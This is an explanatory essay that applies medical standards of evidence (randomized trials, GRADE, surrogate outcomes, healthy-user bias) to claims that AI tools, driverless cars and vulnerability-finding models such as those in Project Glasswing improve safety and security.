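# Standards of evidence for claims that AI improves safety and security

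## What is being claimed, and how medicine ranks evidence

Standards of evidence are rules for judging how far research supports a claim. Medicine has a long-tested set of them because a treatment that sounds right can still do nothing or cause harm. Companies, governments and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now make claims similar to those made for treatments, saying that using an AI system will mean fewer people or computers come to harm. Whether to believe such a claim depends on what it compares and how the people making it got their numbers.

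### Three claims about AI

Many large organizations run a security operations center (SOC), a team that reviews security alerts and responds to attacks. Software on laptops, servers and network equipment alerts the team to suspicious activity, such as a login from an unusual country or a file that resembles known malware. An analyst first decides whether the alert is a false alarm, a step called triage. If the alert is real, the team traces what the intruder accessed, cuts infected machines off from the network, locks stolen accounts and restores what the attack damaged. Speed matters because an intruder with more time can reach more systems.

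Sellers of AI tools promise to make this work faster. *What Clinical Trials Can Teach Us* (Begoli, Bridges and colleagues, 2021) describes tools that learn how users and machines normally behave and flag departures, which are meant to help defenders find intruders sooner, and tools that automate part of the triage and response. The four researchers, who test such products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, had by then met a few dozen vendors and found that salesmanship tended to obscure the technical merits. Some promises come with figures. For example, IBM's yearly report on data breaches links heavy use of security AI with lower breach costs.

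Another kind of claim is about AI that takes over a dangerous task from a human. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, publishes a running comparison of its cars with human drivers. By the end of June 2026, the cars had driven about 271 million miles without a human driver. The company reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had, or 55 fewer crashes. Carscoops used the figure in a headline that September, *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026). In June, Waymo (2026) had reported 94%, based on 220 million miles.

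Developers also make safety claims about parts of their own models. In early 2025 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, reported on a pair of filters that screen what users type and what the model answers. The filters are meant to block jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a model into giving help it should refuse. The company said that in automated tests the filters cut the share of jailbreaks that worked from 86% to 4.4%.

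### What would have happened otherwise

All of these are causal claims, because each attributes a change in an outcome to an intervention (the tool, the driverless car, the filter). Making such a claim means comparing what happened with what would have happened to the same people or organizations, over the same period, without the intervention. Statisticians call that alternative the counterfactual.

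Let Y(1) be a company's losses from attacks over one year if it runs an AI tool, and Y(0) its losses over the same year if it does not. The causal effect of the tool on that company is Y(1) − Y(0). The company either runs the tool or doesn't, so only one of the two losses can be observed. Better record-keeping cannot recover the other. Last year's losses cannot replace it by themselves, because the attackers, the staff and the rest of the software have all changed since then.

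Waymo's reported 95% reduction in serious crashes depends heavily on an estimate of how many crashes human drivers would have had. If 55 fewer crashes amount to a 95% reduction, the estimate for human drivers is about 58, compared with about three crashes that Waymo's cars actually had. The estimate is based on human drivers' crash rates and describes what would happen "if they were to drive the same distance in the areas we operate". Anyone disputing the 95% figure will therefore learn more from examining this estimate than from recounting Waymo's crashes.

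The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American insurers fund, made its own estimate from roughly 50 million Waymo miles. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers, or 68% fewer, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). This does not contradict the 95%, because a human rate of 4.06 is about nineteen times the serious-crash rate that Waymo's own figures imply, so the institute must have counted much milder crashes as well. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) gives reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and only 35% in San Francisco. The cars may have less of an advantage on San Francisco's streets, or the human benchmark may fit that city less well, but the percentages alone cannot show which.

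Sometimes we can be almost certain what would have happened without the intervention. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a guide to rating medical evidence, gives the example of colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel. A study of more than 97,000 outpatients found 0.85 perforated bowels per 1,000 procedures. Bowels almost never perforate by themselves in a given month, so nobody needs a comparison group to see what caused the injuries. Studies of breaches and car crashes do need a comparison group, because these events happen all the time without the intervention, and most organizations get through most years without a serious incident whatever they have installed.

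AI filters more closely resemble the colonoscopy case, but only in part. An engineer can send the same prompt to a model with the filters on and then off, and see both outcomes, though the replies vary somewhat at random. This shows how the filters handle that prompt, but not whether fewer people come to harm, because a blocked user might rephrase the request, switch to another model, or never have been able to carry out the plan anyway.

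Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) point out in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* that a system can predict outcomes well, yet acting on its predictions may not improve those outcomes. Improvement depends on how people and institutions respond. A malware detector may classify 99% of test files correctly and still prevent no breaches if analysts ignore its alerts or the old detector would have caught the same files.

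### Confounding, and what randomization does about it

Nobody can observe the same company both with and without a tool, so researchers compare groups. In an observational study, people or organizations choose whether to use the intervention, and the researcher only records what follows. Those who choose it usually differ from those who don't. When such a difference also affects the outcome, it distorts the comparison, a problem called confounding.

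Guyatt and colleagues describe a well-known case in which several studies found that people who drank more coffee had higher rates of pancreatic cancer. The actual cause was smoking. Smokers drank more coffee than other people, and the more they smoked, the more coffee they drank.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that coffee has no effect on the cancer, and that over some period 20 in every 1,000 smokers get it and 10 in every 1,000 non-smokers do. Suppose also that 6,000 of 10,000 coffee drinkers smoke, but only 2,000 of 10,000 abstainers do. The coffee drinkers will have 120 + 40 = 160 cancers and the abstainers 40 + 80 = 120, so coffee will appear to raise the risk by a third.

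Mukundan and colleagues set out the standard formula for the error caused by omitted variables. In this simple case, the error is the effect of the missing factor multiplied by the difference in how common that factor is between the groups. Smoking adds 10 cancers per 1,000 people, and the share of smokers differs by 40 percentage points, so the comparison is off by 4 cancers per 1,000 people, which accounts for exactly the 40 extra cancers. A factor therefore confounds a comparison only if it affects the outcome and is more common in one group than in the other. The error can also make something useless look protective. If firms that buy an AI tool are more likely to have a well-funded security team, and such teams prevent breaches, buyers will suffer fewer breaches than non-buyers even if the tool does nothing.

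One remedy is to compare people who are alike in the confounding factor. Among smokers in the example, coffee drinkers and people who don't drink it have the same cancer rate, so the false effect disappears. But this adjustment works only for factors that researchers thought of and measured accurately. The confounding that remains is called residual confounding, and researchers can rarely show that there is none.

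A randomized controlled trial (RCT) avoids this problem by letting chance decide who gets the intervention and who gets the comparator, which is whatever the intervention is being compared with. If researchers assigned the same 20,000 people to coffee or no coffee by coin toss, about 4,000 of the 8,000 smokers would end up in each group, and each group would have about 140 cancers. This would happen even if nobody measured smoking or suspected that it mattered. Because a coin toss has no connection with anything about the person, diet, genes and all other traits even out too, including ones that no researcher has heard of.

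This is why a comparison group can stand in for the counterfactual. The two groups differ at the start only by chance, so Y(0) is on average the same in both. The abstainers' results can therefore be used to estimate the average outcome the coffee drinkers would have had without coffee, though the trial can't show what would have happened to any one person.

Chance can still make the two groups in a trial differ. In a trial of twenty people, it will often leave their smoking rates 20 percentage points or more apart, while with 20,000 people the gap is usually less than one point. A trial report therefore gives a confidence interval, a range of effects compatible with the data, which narrows as the trial grows. A larger sample does not remove confounding in an observational study, so a study of a million people who chose for themselves whether to drink coffee would give a very precise but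 wrong estimate of coffee's effect.

### How medicine came to rank evidence

Doctors did not always ask for comparisons of this kind. In his 1972 book *Effectiveness and Efficiency*, the Scottish doctor Archie Cochrane complained that many accepted practices had no randomized trials behind them, as *How to review and assess a systematic review and meta-analysis article* recounts. *Evidence-Based Medicine*, a short history by Zimerman (2013), traces the movement that took up this complaint to a course at McMaster University's medical school in Ontario. David Sackett began the course in 1978 to teach doctors to read studies critically. Gordon Guyatt, a younger colleague, coined the name "evidence-based medicine" in 1991, and it reached a wide audience through an article in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* on 4 November 1992. By Zimerman's account, the methods were almost 25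 years old by then, but the catchy name and the backing of a leading journal were new.

*Evidence-Based Medicine* (Evidence-Based Medicine Working Group, 1992) opens with a 43-year-old man who has just had his first seizure and wants to know if he will have another. Under the old way of working, the junior doctor tells him what a senior colleague told her, that the risk is high. Under the new way, she searches the literature, which takes half an hour and costs $2.68, and finds a sound study that puts the risk at 43% to 51% within a year. After 18 months without a seizure, the risk would probably be below 20%.

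The group saw a place for doctors' experience and their knowledge of how diseases work, but held that neither was enough, because a treatment that should work on biological grounds may not. It put "a much lower value on authority". It also warned teachers against letting students dismiss every study that is not randomized.

In 1979, a Canadian task force on periodic health examinations sorted evidence into three levels. *Systems for grading the quality of evidence and the strength of recommendations* (Atkins, Eccles and colleagues, 2004) summarizes these as good evidence from randomized trials, fair evidence from cohort and case-control studies, and poor evidence from expert opinion. A cohort study follows people with and without the intervention forward in time. A case-control study starts with people who have and have not had the outcome and looks back at who received the intervention.

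By 2000 the task force had divided the middle level into three, as *Methodology of the Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care* (2000) shows. *The association between research design and the perceived treatment effectiveness* describes other versions, often drawn as a pyramid, that place systematic reviews at the top. A systematic review uses a stated method to gather all the studies on a question, and often pools their results in a statistical summary called a meta-analysis. The right-hand column below gives the equivalent of each level for an AI security tool.

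| Level | Evidence in medicine | An equivalent for an AI security tool |
|---|---|---|
| Top of later pyramids | Systematic review of randomized trials | Every trial of such tools, found by a planned search and combined |
| I | At least one well-designed randomized trial | Chance decides which security teams get the tool |
| II-1 | Controlled trial without randomization | Managers pick the teams that get it, and researchers compare them with the rest |
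| II-2 | Cohort or case-control study | Researchers count breaches among buyers and non-buyers, or look back from breached and unbreached firms |
| II-3 | Comparison between times or places | Breaches in the year before the purchase and the year after |
| III | Expert opinion, descriptive reports | A security chief's testimonial, or a customer story |

The ranking follows from the previous argument. Higher-ranked types of evidence use comparison groups that are more believable substitutes for the counterfactual, while the lowest-ranked types often have no comparison group.

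### GRADE: rating the certainty of a finding

A ranking of study designs does not settle whether a small, badly run trial should still count as level I, or what to do when good trials disagree. Atkins and colleagues raised these questions, which led an informal group of researchers to develop GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), a system that more than 100 organizations, including the World Health Organization, have adopted. *Completing 'Summary of findings' tables and grading the certainty of the evidence* (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024) describes GRADE in the handbook of Cochrane, a network that produces systematic reviews.

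GRADE rates the certainty of a whole body of evidence, not of single studies. Certainty here means confidence that an estimated effect is close to the true one. The meanings of the four levels below follow *Protocol for the practice guideline for traditional Chinese medicine preventive treatment*, and the matching verbs come from *Effects of Remote Patient Monitoring on Health Care Utilization*.

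| Certainty | Meaning | How to word a benefit |
|---|---|---|
| High | The true effect lies close to the estimate | "reduces" |
| Moderate | It is probably close, but could be substantially different | "probably reduces" |
| Low | It may be substantially different | "may reduce" |
| Very low | It is likely to be substantially different | "it is uncertain whether it reduces" |

Evidence from randomized trials starts with a rating of high, while evidence from observational studies starts at low because of confounding. Reviewers then look for reasons to change the rating. A serious problem usually lowers it by one level and a very serious problem by two, but no rating can go below very low.

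Five kinds of problem lower the rating. Risk of bias covers faults in how researchers ran the studies, such as being able to foresee who would get which treatment, losing track of many patients, or letting people who knew the treatment judge the result. In one comparison of back surgery with conservative care, the evidence came from a single study in which the surgeon gave a crude rating of the outcome, and Schünemann and colleagues lower the rating by two levels for that. Inconsistency means that results differ widely between studies and nobody can explain why. Indirectness means that the studies involved different patients, another comparator, or an easier measurement in place of the outcome people care about. Imprecision means too few participants or events, and so a wide confidence interval. Publication bias is the suspicion that studies with unwelcome results were never published, and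 the typical warning sign is a set of small studies all paid for by industry.

Reviewers judge certainty separately for each outcome, and the results can differ a lot. Schünemann and colleagues show this with nine trials of compression stockings on long flights. For blood clots without symptoms, the trials found a risk ratio of 0.10, meaning that passengers in stockings had a tenth of the risk of those without, and the certainty was high. For inflamed surface veins, the estimate was also favorable, but the certainty was lowered one level because the interval ran from 0.18 to 1.13, which includes a small increase in risk. The certainty for swollen legs was low because the measure was unvalidated and the people using it knew who had worn the stockings. The trials could not estimate a relative effect on the outcomes passengers actually fear, because none of the 2,821 people in them died or had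 a clot with symptoms or a clot in the lung.

Three things can raise a rating, mostly for observational studies. One is a very large effect, since confounding strong enough to produce it would be hard to miss. Guyatt and colleagues suggest considering a one-level increase when a risk ratio is above 2 or below 0.5, and two levels when it is above 5 or below 0.2, provided the studies are otherwise sound. In observational studies of bicycle helmets, the odds of a head injury with a helmet were about 0.31 of the odds without, which qualifies for one level. Waymo's 95% reduction would be a risk ratio of 0.05, well below the 0.2 threshold for two levels, if the human benchmark is fair.

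A dose-response gradient, in which more of the intervention goes with more of the effect, can also raise the rating. The painkiller rofecoxib raised the risk of heart and circulatory trouble by about a third at lower doses and more than doubled it at higher ones, as one would expect if the drug were the cause. But a confounding factor can also produce a gradient. Pancreatic cancer rose with coffee drinking because people who drank more coffee also smoked more.

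The remaining reason for raising a rating applies when every plausible bias would have hidden the effect, but the effect appears anyway. A review covering 38 million patients found higher death rates in for-profit private hospitals than in not-for-profit ones, although the not-for-profit hospitals probably had sicker patients. This confounding would have made the for-profit hospitals look better, so the true gap is, if anything, wider than the review found. The equivalent in security would be a tool bought mainly by the firms that attackers target most, if those firms then had fewer breaches than everyone else. Core GRADE, the simplified 2025 version, keeps large effects and dose-response gradients as reasons for raising a rating but drops this one.

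## Restating the claim so that it can be tested

Nobody can rate the certainty of a claim without knowing what it means. "AI strengthens cyber defence" could mean that analysts get through alerts faster, or that fewer intruders break in, and evidence for one may not support the other. A claim this vague can also never be shown to be false, because some measurement will have improved.

### Writing down the question

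The Cochrane handbook has a standard way to make a question testable. In *Determining the scope of the review and the questions it will address*, Thomas, Kneale and colleagues (2024) build each question from a population, an intervention, a comparator and an outcome (PICO). Reviewers must define all four in advance and look for harms as well as benefits. The handbook also includes a warning that authors can pick a narrow question because it will give the answer they want. Claims about AI need a time span too, since attackers and software change within months.

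| Part | What to write down | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Who uses the tool, and what attacks they face | Hospitals with 500 to 5,000 staff and their own SOC |
| Intervention | Product, version, settings, and who acts on the output | An AI triage tool, version 3.1, that may close low-risk alerts without an analyst |
| Comparator | What the same organizations would do otherwise | The same alert software and number of analysts, without the AI tool |
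| Outcome | Events that someone can count, including harms | Intrusions that reach patient records; real attacks that the tool closes as false alarms |
| Time span | When counting starts and stops | The twelve months after installation |

The vague claim then becomes a question whose answer could be no. Among hospitals of this size, does adding the tool reduce the number of intrusions that reach patient records over twelve months, compared with the same software and staff without it?

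An argument about a model can depend entirely on which version was tested. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking to release generally. Some people replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on tests. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by a research group that tracks AI progress, found that some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and that the version released in April was clearly stronger.

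The same model can also look much more or less dangerous depending on the test's settings. Two of the tests in that review measure how well a model writes exploits, which are working attacks that use a known flaw, but one test leaves the target's standard protections on and the other switches them off.

Sellers leave out the comparator more often than any other part of the claim. Almost any tool looks good compared with no tool, but most buyers already run older software, and the money for the new tool could pay for another analyst instead.

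### From benchmark scores to losses

Researchers can measure the effect of an AI security tool at several points. They can score its model on a benchmark, which is a standard set of test problems. A model that scores well should help analysts work faster and more accurately, and so resolve incidents sooner. Faster responses should then leave fewer systems compromised, which should reduce losses.

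Compromises and losses are final outcomes, the harm people care about. The earlier measurements are surrogate outcomes, which researchers use instead because they are quicker and cheaper to collect. Trials of AI tools from Microsoft and Dropzone, for instance, measured analysts' speed and accuracy. In *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact*, Wilder and Zhou (2025) complain that AI researchers often stop even earlier, once a system is in use.

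A high score may not carry over to real work. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024), a review of eighteen studies of security measures, describes a paper exercise that tested the British government's Cyber Essentials scheme. Researchers drew 200 software flaws at random and found that 137 could affect four imaginary companies. The scheme's measures dealt at least partly with 98.5% of those 137. But real attackers don't choose flaws at random, and real companies install fixes late. People also use tools in unexpected ways. In a trial by the research group METR, experienced programmers took longer with AI help, although they believed it had sped them up.

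Handling each alert faster may barely shorten an incident. If an analyst takes ten minutes to judge an alert instead of twenty, and the team then waits two days for permission to shut down a server, the incident is only ten minutes shorter. The average incident time can also fall just because the tool opens hundreds of trivial incidents that the team closes immediately.

A shorter incident also does not always mean less damage. If an intruder copies the customer database in the first hour, responding in two days instead of three does not prevent that harm. But *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* points out that many infected machines cause no loss because the team cleans them up in time.

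The same review gives an example in which a security measure's effect on one outcome did not predict its effect on another. In a study of Microsoft accounts, multi-factor authentication, which asks users for a second proof of identity besides a password, cut the risk of account takeover by 99%. But when the insurance broker Marsh linked eleven security measures to its clients' insurance claims, multi-factor authentication was associated with the smallest reduction in claims. The review suggests that companies may roll it out unevenly, or that Marsh's large clients face more capable attackers. Marsh also compared clients on one measure at a time, so confounding could explain part of the difference.

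### Heart drugs that fixed the wrong thing

A famous case in medicine shows that surrogate measures can mislead. After a heart attack, many people have extra heartbeats, in which the main pumping chamber contracts before it has filled. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains that these can turn into a chaotic rhythm that stops the heart from pumping. Patients with more than ten extra beats an hour have a much higher risk of sudden death, so doctors expected drugs that suppress the beats to save lives.

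The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this from June 1987 with three drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine. All patients first tried a drug openly so that researchers could see whether it suppressed their extra heartbeats. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), a drug did so in 1,727 of 2,309 patients. Only those patients were then randomly assigned to the drug or a placebo, and neither they nor their doctors knew which they were taking. Everyone in the comparison had therefore already responded to treatment, as judged by the surrogate.

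By the end of March 1989, 56 of 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of 725 taking a placebo, and the researchers stopped both drugs. Journal Watch (1991) gives the final count, after an average of ten months, as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) and 26 among 743 on placebo (3.5%). That is roughly one extra death for every 21 people treated. Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)* records that the trial of moricizine also ended early, in August 1991, because of excess deaths.

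The extra beats did predict death, and the drugs did suppress them. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *Validated Surrogate Endpoint* (2016), part of a glossary by two American health agencies, explains that such a correlation is necessary but not sufficient, because a treatment can also affect the final outcome in some other way.

The same thing could happen in a SOC. Suppose well-run teams handle alerts quickly and suffer few breaches. A manager installs an AI tool that halves the time per alert, partly by dismissing more alerts as false alarms. The team's handling times now look like those of a well-run team, but more intruders get through.

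Some surrogates deserve trust. Regulators accept lower blood pressure as evidence that a drug prevents strokes, and less HIV in the blood as evidence that a drug controls the disease. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group generally asks for a clear biological mechanism and, in most cases, several randomized trials in which the effect on the surrogate predicted the effect on the final outcome. Cyber defence is far from meeting that standard. None of the eighteen studies in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* was a randomized trial.

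CAST also shows why the question should specify the population. A finding of harm can be overgeneralized as easily as a finding of benefit. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors applied CAST's result to people with quite different heart conditions, whom the trial had never enrolled.

### Planted flaws in the AI Cyber Challenge

AI now gets impressive results in finding software flaws, mistakes in a program that an attacker could use. DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, ran a contest from 2023 to 2025 for AI systems that find such flaws and write patches to fix them. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes the final. Seven teams' systems worked for about 143 hours without human help, and each team could spend up to $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on AI models. The organizers planted flaws in real open-source software, whose code anyone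 can read. They based most of these flaws on old ones but wrote them by hand, so that a model could not simply remember the answer. A patch earned up to six points if the program still worked afterwards, and proof that a flaw existed earned up to two.

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43. DARPA originally gave the number of planted flaws as 70 and later corrected it. The 43 patched flaws are 68% of all those planted and 80% of those found, but DARPA incorrectly gives 68% as the share of found flaws that were patched.

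These are good results for systems working without human help, but they have some gaps as evidence about an intervention. The 54 flaws are the combined total of seven systems, and few buyers would run all seven. No human team worked on the same code for comparison. DARPA instead compares the final with the 2024 semifinal, when teams found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%. But the semifinal used different software, and a team could submit a patch only for a flaw it had found itself, as Zhang and colleagues explain. The final dropped this condition, which may account for some of the rise in patching.

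The advertised cost of about $152 per task needs the same care. DARPA compares it with bug bounties, the rewards of hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars that companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts several things as a successful task, including correctly judging someone else's bug report. The slides put total spending at $359,000, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw patched, although that money also paid for the search for real flaws and any work that teams duplicated.

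The systems also found 18 real flaws, six in C programs and twelve in Java programs, and produced patches for eleven of the Java flaws. The share of real flaws they found is unknown because nobody knows how many the code contained. The number of planted flaws is known, but they may be easier or harder to find than real ones. Cybersecurity Dive reports that after the contest the teams had to modify their systems to find real flaws and to write reports that people could read. By March 2026 they had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux.

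### Project Glasswing

The largest claims in this area come from Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic lets other organizations search their own software with Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that the company and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws. Anthropic was also scanning more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. Anthropic (2026) keeps a running count of the open-source flaws its models have found. On 2 November, the count was as follows.

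| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 629 |

The outside firms confirmed 94% of the candidates they reviewed, so very few were false alarms. That rate may not hold for all 37,966 candidates, because Anthropic sends the ones that look most serious for review first. The flaws counted as "real" also include some that someone else had already reported and some that the maintainers don't plan to fix. And 3,225 of the reports went to maintainers without outside review. Anthropic calls the number of confirmed flaws only "one proxy for impact" and considers patches a more reliable, though slow, proxy.

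Flaws also often turn out to be less severe than the model rated them. By May, reviewers had assessed 1,752 of the open-source flaws that the model rated high or critical, and agreed with that rating for 62% of them. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, later compared the model's ratings with the maintainers' where both were public. The model rated 91.5% of these flaws high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Maintainers had already patched 18 of the flaws before Anthropic reported them. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about flaws that attackers use and so has an interest in persuading people that most flaws matter less.

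In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) noted that hardly any of the flaws counted in the May figures had a patch, and he objected to having to take the company's word for the rest. Anthropic says that publishing details before users have a fix would put them at risk. This is true, but withholding the details leaves outsiders unable to check most of the count.

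Even if every flaw is real, we still need to know how many of them an older model would have found. Epoch AI found that 21 large organizations published 142% more flaws of high or critical severity in April than the 2025 level, and 262% more in May. But Glasswing also came with up to $100 million in free use of the model. The organizations had both a new model and far more to spend on searching, so we can't tell from the increase how much the model itself added.

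Two cases give conflicting evidence about whether Mythos Preview finds more flaws than earlier tools. It found one low-severity flaw in curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, whose maintainers had already used several AI scanners. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that it did better than the earlier tools. But it found 271 flaws in one release of Mozilla's Firefox browser, over ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had found in a release shortly before. That looks like a real advance, but Anthropic doesn't say how much effort went into each search.

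Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in writing exploits, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months, and that its advantage in finding flaws is unclear. The model probably helps more by raising fewer false alarms and ranking flaws better. This reading seems fair, but writing exploits is mainly an attacker's skill, even if it also helps a defender prove that a flaw is real. Of the roughly fifteen benchmarks behind the seven-month figure, only one is explicitly about defence.

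### From flaws found to attacks prevented

Attackers never use most of the flaws that researchers publish. *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2025), from the American standards agency NIST, cites a study that found signs of use for only 5%. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) gives a lower figure. In the first half of 2026, the number of flaws newly known to be exploited was 1.4% of the number published. Attackers had used 14 of the 1,061 flaws credited to AI-assisted discovery, and one of the 126 published flaws that Garrity traced to Glasswing.

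If Anthropic's 629 patched flaws were typical, attackers would have used about 31 of them at the 5% rate, or about 9 at the 1.4% rate. This rough calculation reduces the headline number of 37,966 candidates to between 9 and 31 flaws that might have mattered by November.

That estimate could be too low. The percentages describe flaws that defenders knew about and could often patch, and attackers might have used more of them if nobody had patched any. Attackers are also getting better AI. Garrity found that 23% of the flaws newly known to be exploited were under attack by the day they were published. Only finding those flaws earlier could have protected the first victims, and this is the best argument for searching with a tool like Mythos Preview.

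It may also be too high. A patch protects only those who install it, and Tenable's *Vulnerability Watch* (2026), which summarizes Verizon's yearly report on breaches, reports that the median time to patch has risen from 32 days. An attacker who loses one flaw can often use another. Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* finds that 38% of exploitation attempts target flaws published more than ten years ago. By Verizon's count, 31% of breaches begin with an exploited flaw, so even perfect software would not prevent the rest, such as those that begin with a stolen password.

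Cancer screening has a similar problem, known as overdiagnosis. When doctors test people without symptoms, some of the tumours they find would never have caused trouble. Suppose that, without screening, doctors find 10 cancers in a town and 4 of the patients die. With screening they find 20, and again 4 die. The survival rate has gone up from 60% to 80%, even though screening saved no one. Something close to this happened in South Korea, where thyroid screening became popular around 2000. By 2011 doctors were diagnosing about fifteen times as many thyroid cancers as in 1993, while thyroid cancer deaths had barely changed.

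A flaw that no attacker would ever have used is like one of those harmless tumours. Finding and fixing it raises the number of flaws found and patches made, but the number of attacks stays the same. Fixing it also takes time that maintainers, often volunteers, could have spent on a more dangerous flaw, just as a patient may undergo surgery for a harmless tumour. Anthropic says that a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average and that some maintainers have asked it to slow down.

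The comparison has limits, because most patches do far less harm than surgery. Attackers also choose which flaws to use, so one that looks harmless today may become dangerous later. According to Epoch AI, two Glasswing partners, Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, found that Mythos Preview could combine several minor flaws into a serious attack. Maintainers therefore have good reason to fix flaws that will probably never matter, but the number they fix is still a surrogate for the harm prevented.

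Cancer screening trials avoid the problem of overdiagnosis by counting deaths from the cancer among everyone offered the test, and Glasswing could be tested in a similar way. The claim would be that, among widely used open-source projects, scanning with Mythos Preview and helping to write patches reduces the number of flaws that attackers exploit over the next two years, compared with spending the same money on older tools. Reviewers and maintainers can't deal with every project at once, so Anthropic could choose at random which projects get the new model first. The trial would need a great many projects, because at an exploitation rate of 1.4%, even a thousand published flaws would include only about fourteen that attackers exploited.

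## Better-protected organizations adopt first: healthy-adopter bias

IBM's yearly report links heavy use of security AI with cheaper breaches. It at least measures a final outcome, the money lost. But each firm chose whether to use AI, and those that did may already have been better run or better protected, in which case they would have lost less anyway. This confounding is healthy-adopter bias. Medical researchers call it healthy-user bias, and some of their cases show how large it can be.

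### Women on hormones and men on placebo

Hormone therapy relieves hot flashes and other symptoms of menopause. American prescriptions for it rose from 13.6 million in 1982 to 31.7 million in 1992, partly because it also seemed to protect the heart. According to *Randomized Trials Built on Sand*, a 1998 meta-analysis of observational studies found that women taking estrogen and progestin had 0.66 times other women's risk of coronary heart disease, and women taking estrogen alone had 0.70 times the risk.

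The Women's Health Initiative, an American trial, then gave more than 16,000 women either the combined hormones or a placebo. In 2002, after about five years, it reported that women on hormones had a 29% higher rate of coronary heart disease (confidence interval 2% to 63%) and a 41% higher rate of strokes than women on the placebo.

The usual explanation is healthy-user bias. According to *Coronary Artery Disease in Women*, women who chose hormones tended to be better off and healthier, to exercise more and to see doctors more often. *Assessing observational studies of medical treatments* mentions one study in which the results came close to those of the trials after researchers adjusted for socioeconomic status.

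But the bias probably doesn't fully explain why the observational studies and the trial disagreed. The combined hormones raise the risk of a heart attack mainly in the first years of use, and the observational studies enrolled women who were already taking them, most of whom were past those years. *Point*, an article about this problem, reports that the observational data agreed with the trial once researchers sorted women by how long they had used hormones.

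The women in the trial were also older, with an average age of 63 according to *Cardiovascular Risk Associated with Menopause and Menopause Hormone Therapy*. *Advances in hormone replacement therapy* gives the trial's relative risk of heart disease as 0.89 for women less than ten years past menopause and 1.71 for those at least twenty years past it. So the two kinds of study disagreed partly because they looked at different groups of women at different times after menopause.

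The Coronary Drug Project gives cleaner evidence of the bias, because it shows up among men who took only a placebo. Between 1966 and 1969, the trial enrolled 8,341 men who had survived a heart attack and gave them one of several drugs or a placebo. One of the drugs, clofibrate, barely changed mortality. Within five years, 20.0% of the men on it had died, compared with 20.9% on placebo. However, *A framework for the design, conduct and interpretation of randomised controlled trials* recounts that about a third of the men had taken less than 80% of their pills, so the investigators wondered whether clofibrate had worked for those who took it properly.

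The placebo group showed why looking only at the men who took most of their pills could not establish whether the drug worked. Among the 2,787 men on placebo, those who took most of their pills had a five-year survival rate 10.9 percentage points higher than those who didn't. A placebo can't prevent deaths from heart disease, so the gap must have come from differences between the men themselves. It appeared even though all of them had already passed a two-month trial run by taking at least 80% of their dummy pills.

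In 1980 the investigators adjusted for many known risk factors and the gap persisted. *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project* (Murray and Hernán, 2018) used better statistical methods, adjusted for 39 measurements from the start of the trial, and repeated most of the adjustment with data from visits every four months. An earlier analysis by Murray and Hernán had cut the gap to 2.5 points, and their main 2018 analysis cut it to about zero, although the confidence interval ran from −12 to +13 points. Adjustment can therefore remove most of this bias if the records are good enough, but researchers who study how companies defend themselves seldom have records like these.

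### A wellness program tested both ways

The Illinois Workplace Wellness Study shows the bias most directly, because researchers got an observational and a randomized estimate from the same workforce. *What Do Workplace Wellness Programs Do?* (Jones, Molitor and Reif, 2020) describes the program they set up at the University of Illinois, which included a health screening, a questionnaire about habits, and classes on subjects such as fitness and weight. The researchers randomly assigned the 4,834 employees who joined the study, giving 3,300 access to the program and 1,534 no access. Of those with access, 56% completed the screening and questionnaire in the first year.

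The researchers estimated the program's effect in two ways. In the first, they ignored the control group and compared people who took part with people who had access but did not take part, much as earlier studies had done. In the second, they compared everyone who had access with everyone who did not, then scaled up the difference to allow for those who had access but never took part. They made each estimate with and without adjusting for factors such as age, salary, earlier spending and answers to a health survey.

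| First-year difference | Observational | Observational, adjusted | Randomized | Randomized, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending per month | −$137 | −$104 | +$18 | +$52 |
| Entered a local running event | +5.9 points | +2.4 points | +0.3 points | −1.1 points |
| Days at the campus gym per year | +3.5 | +2.2 | −0.1 | +0.8 |
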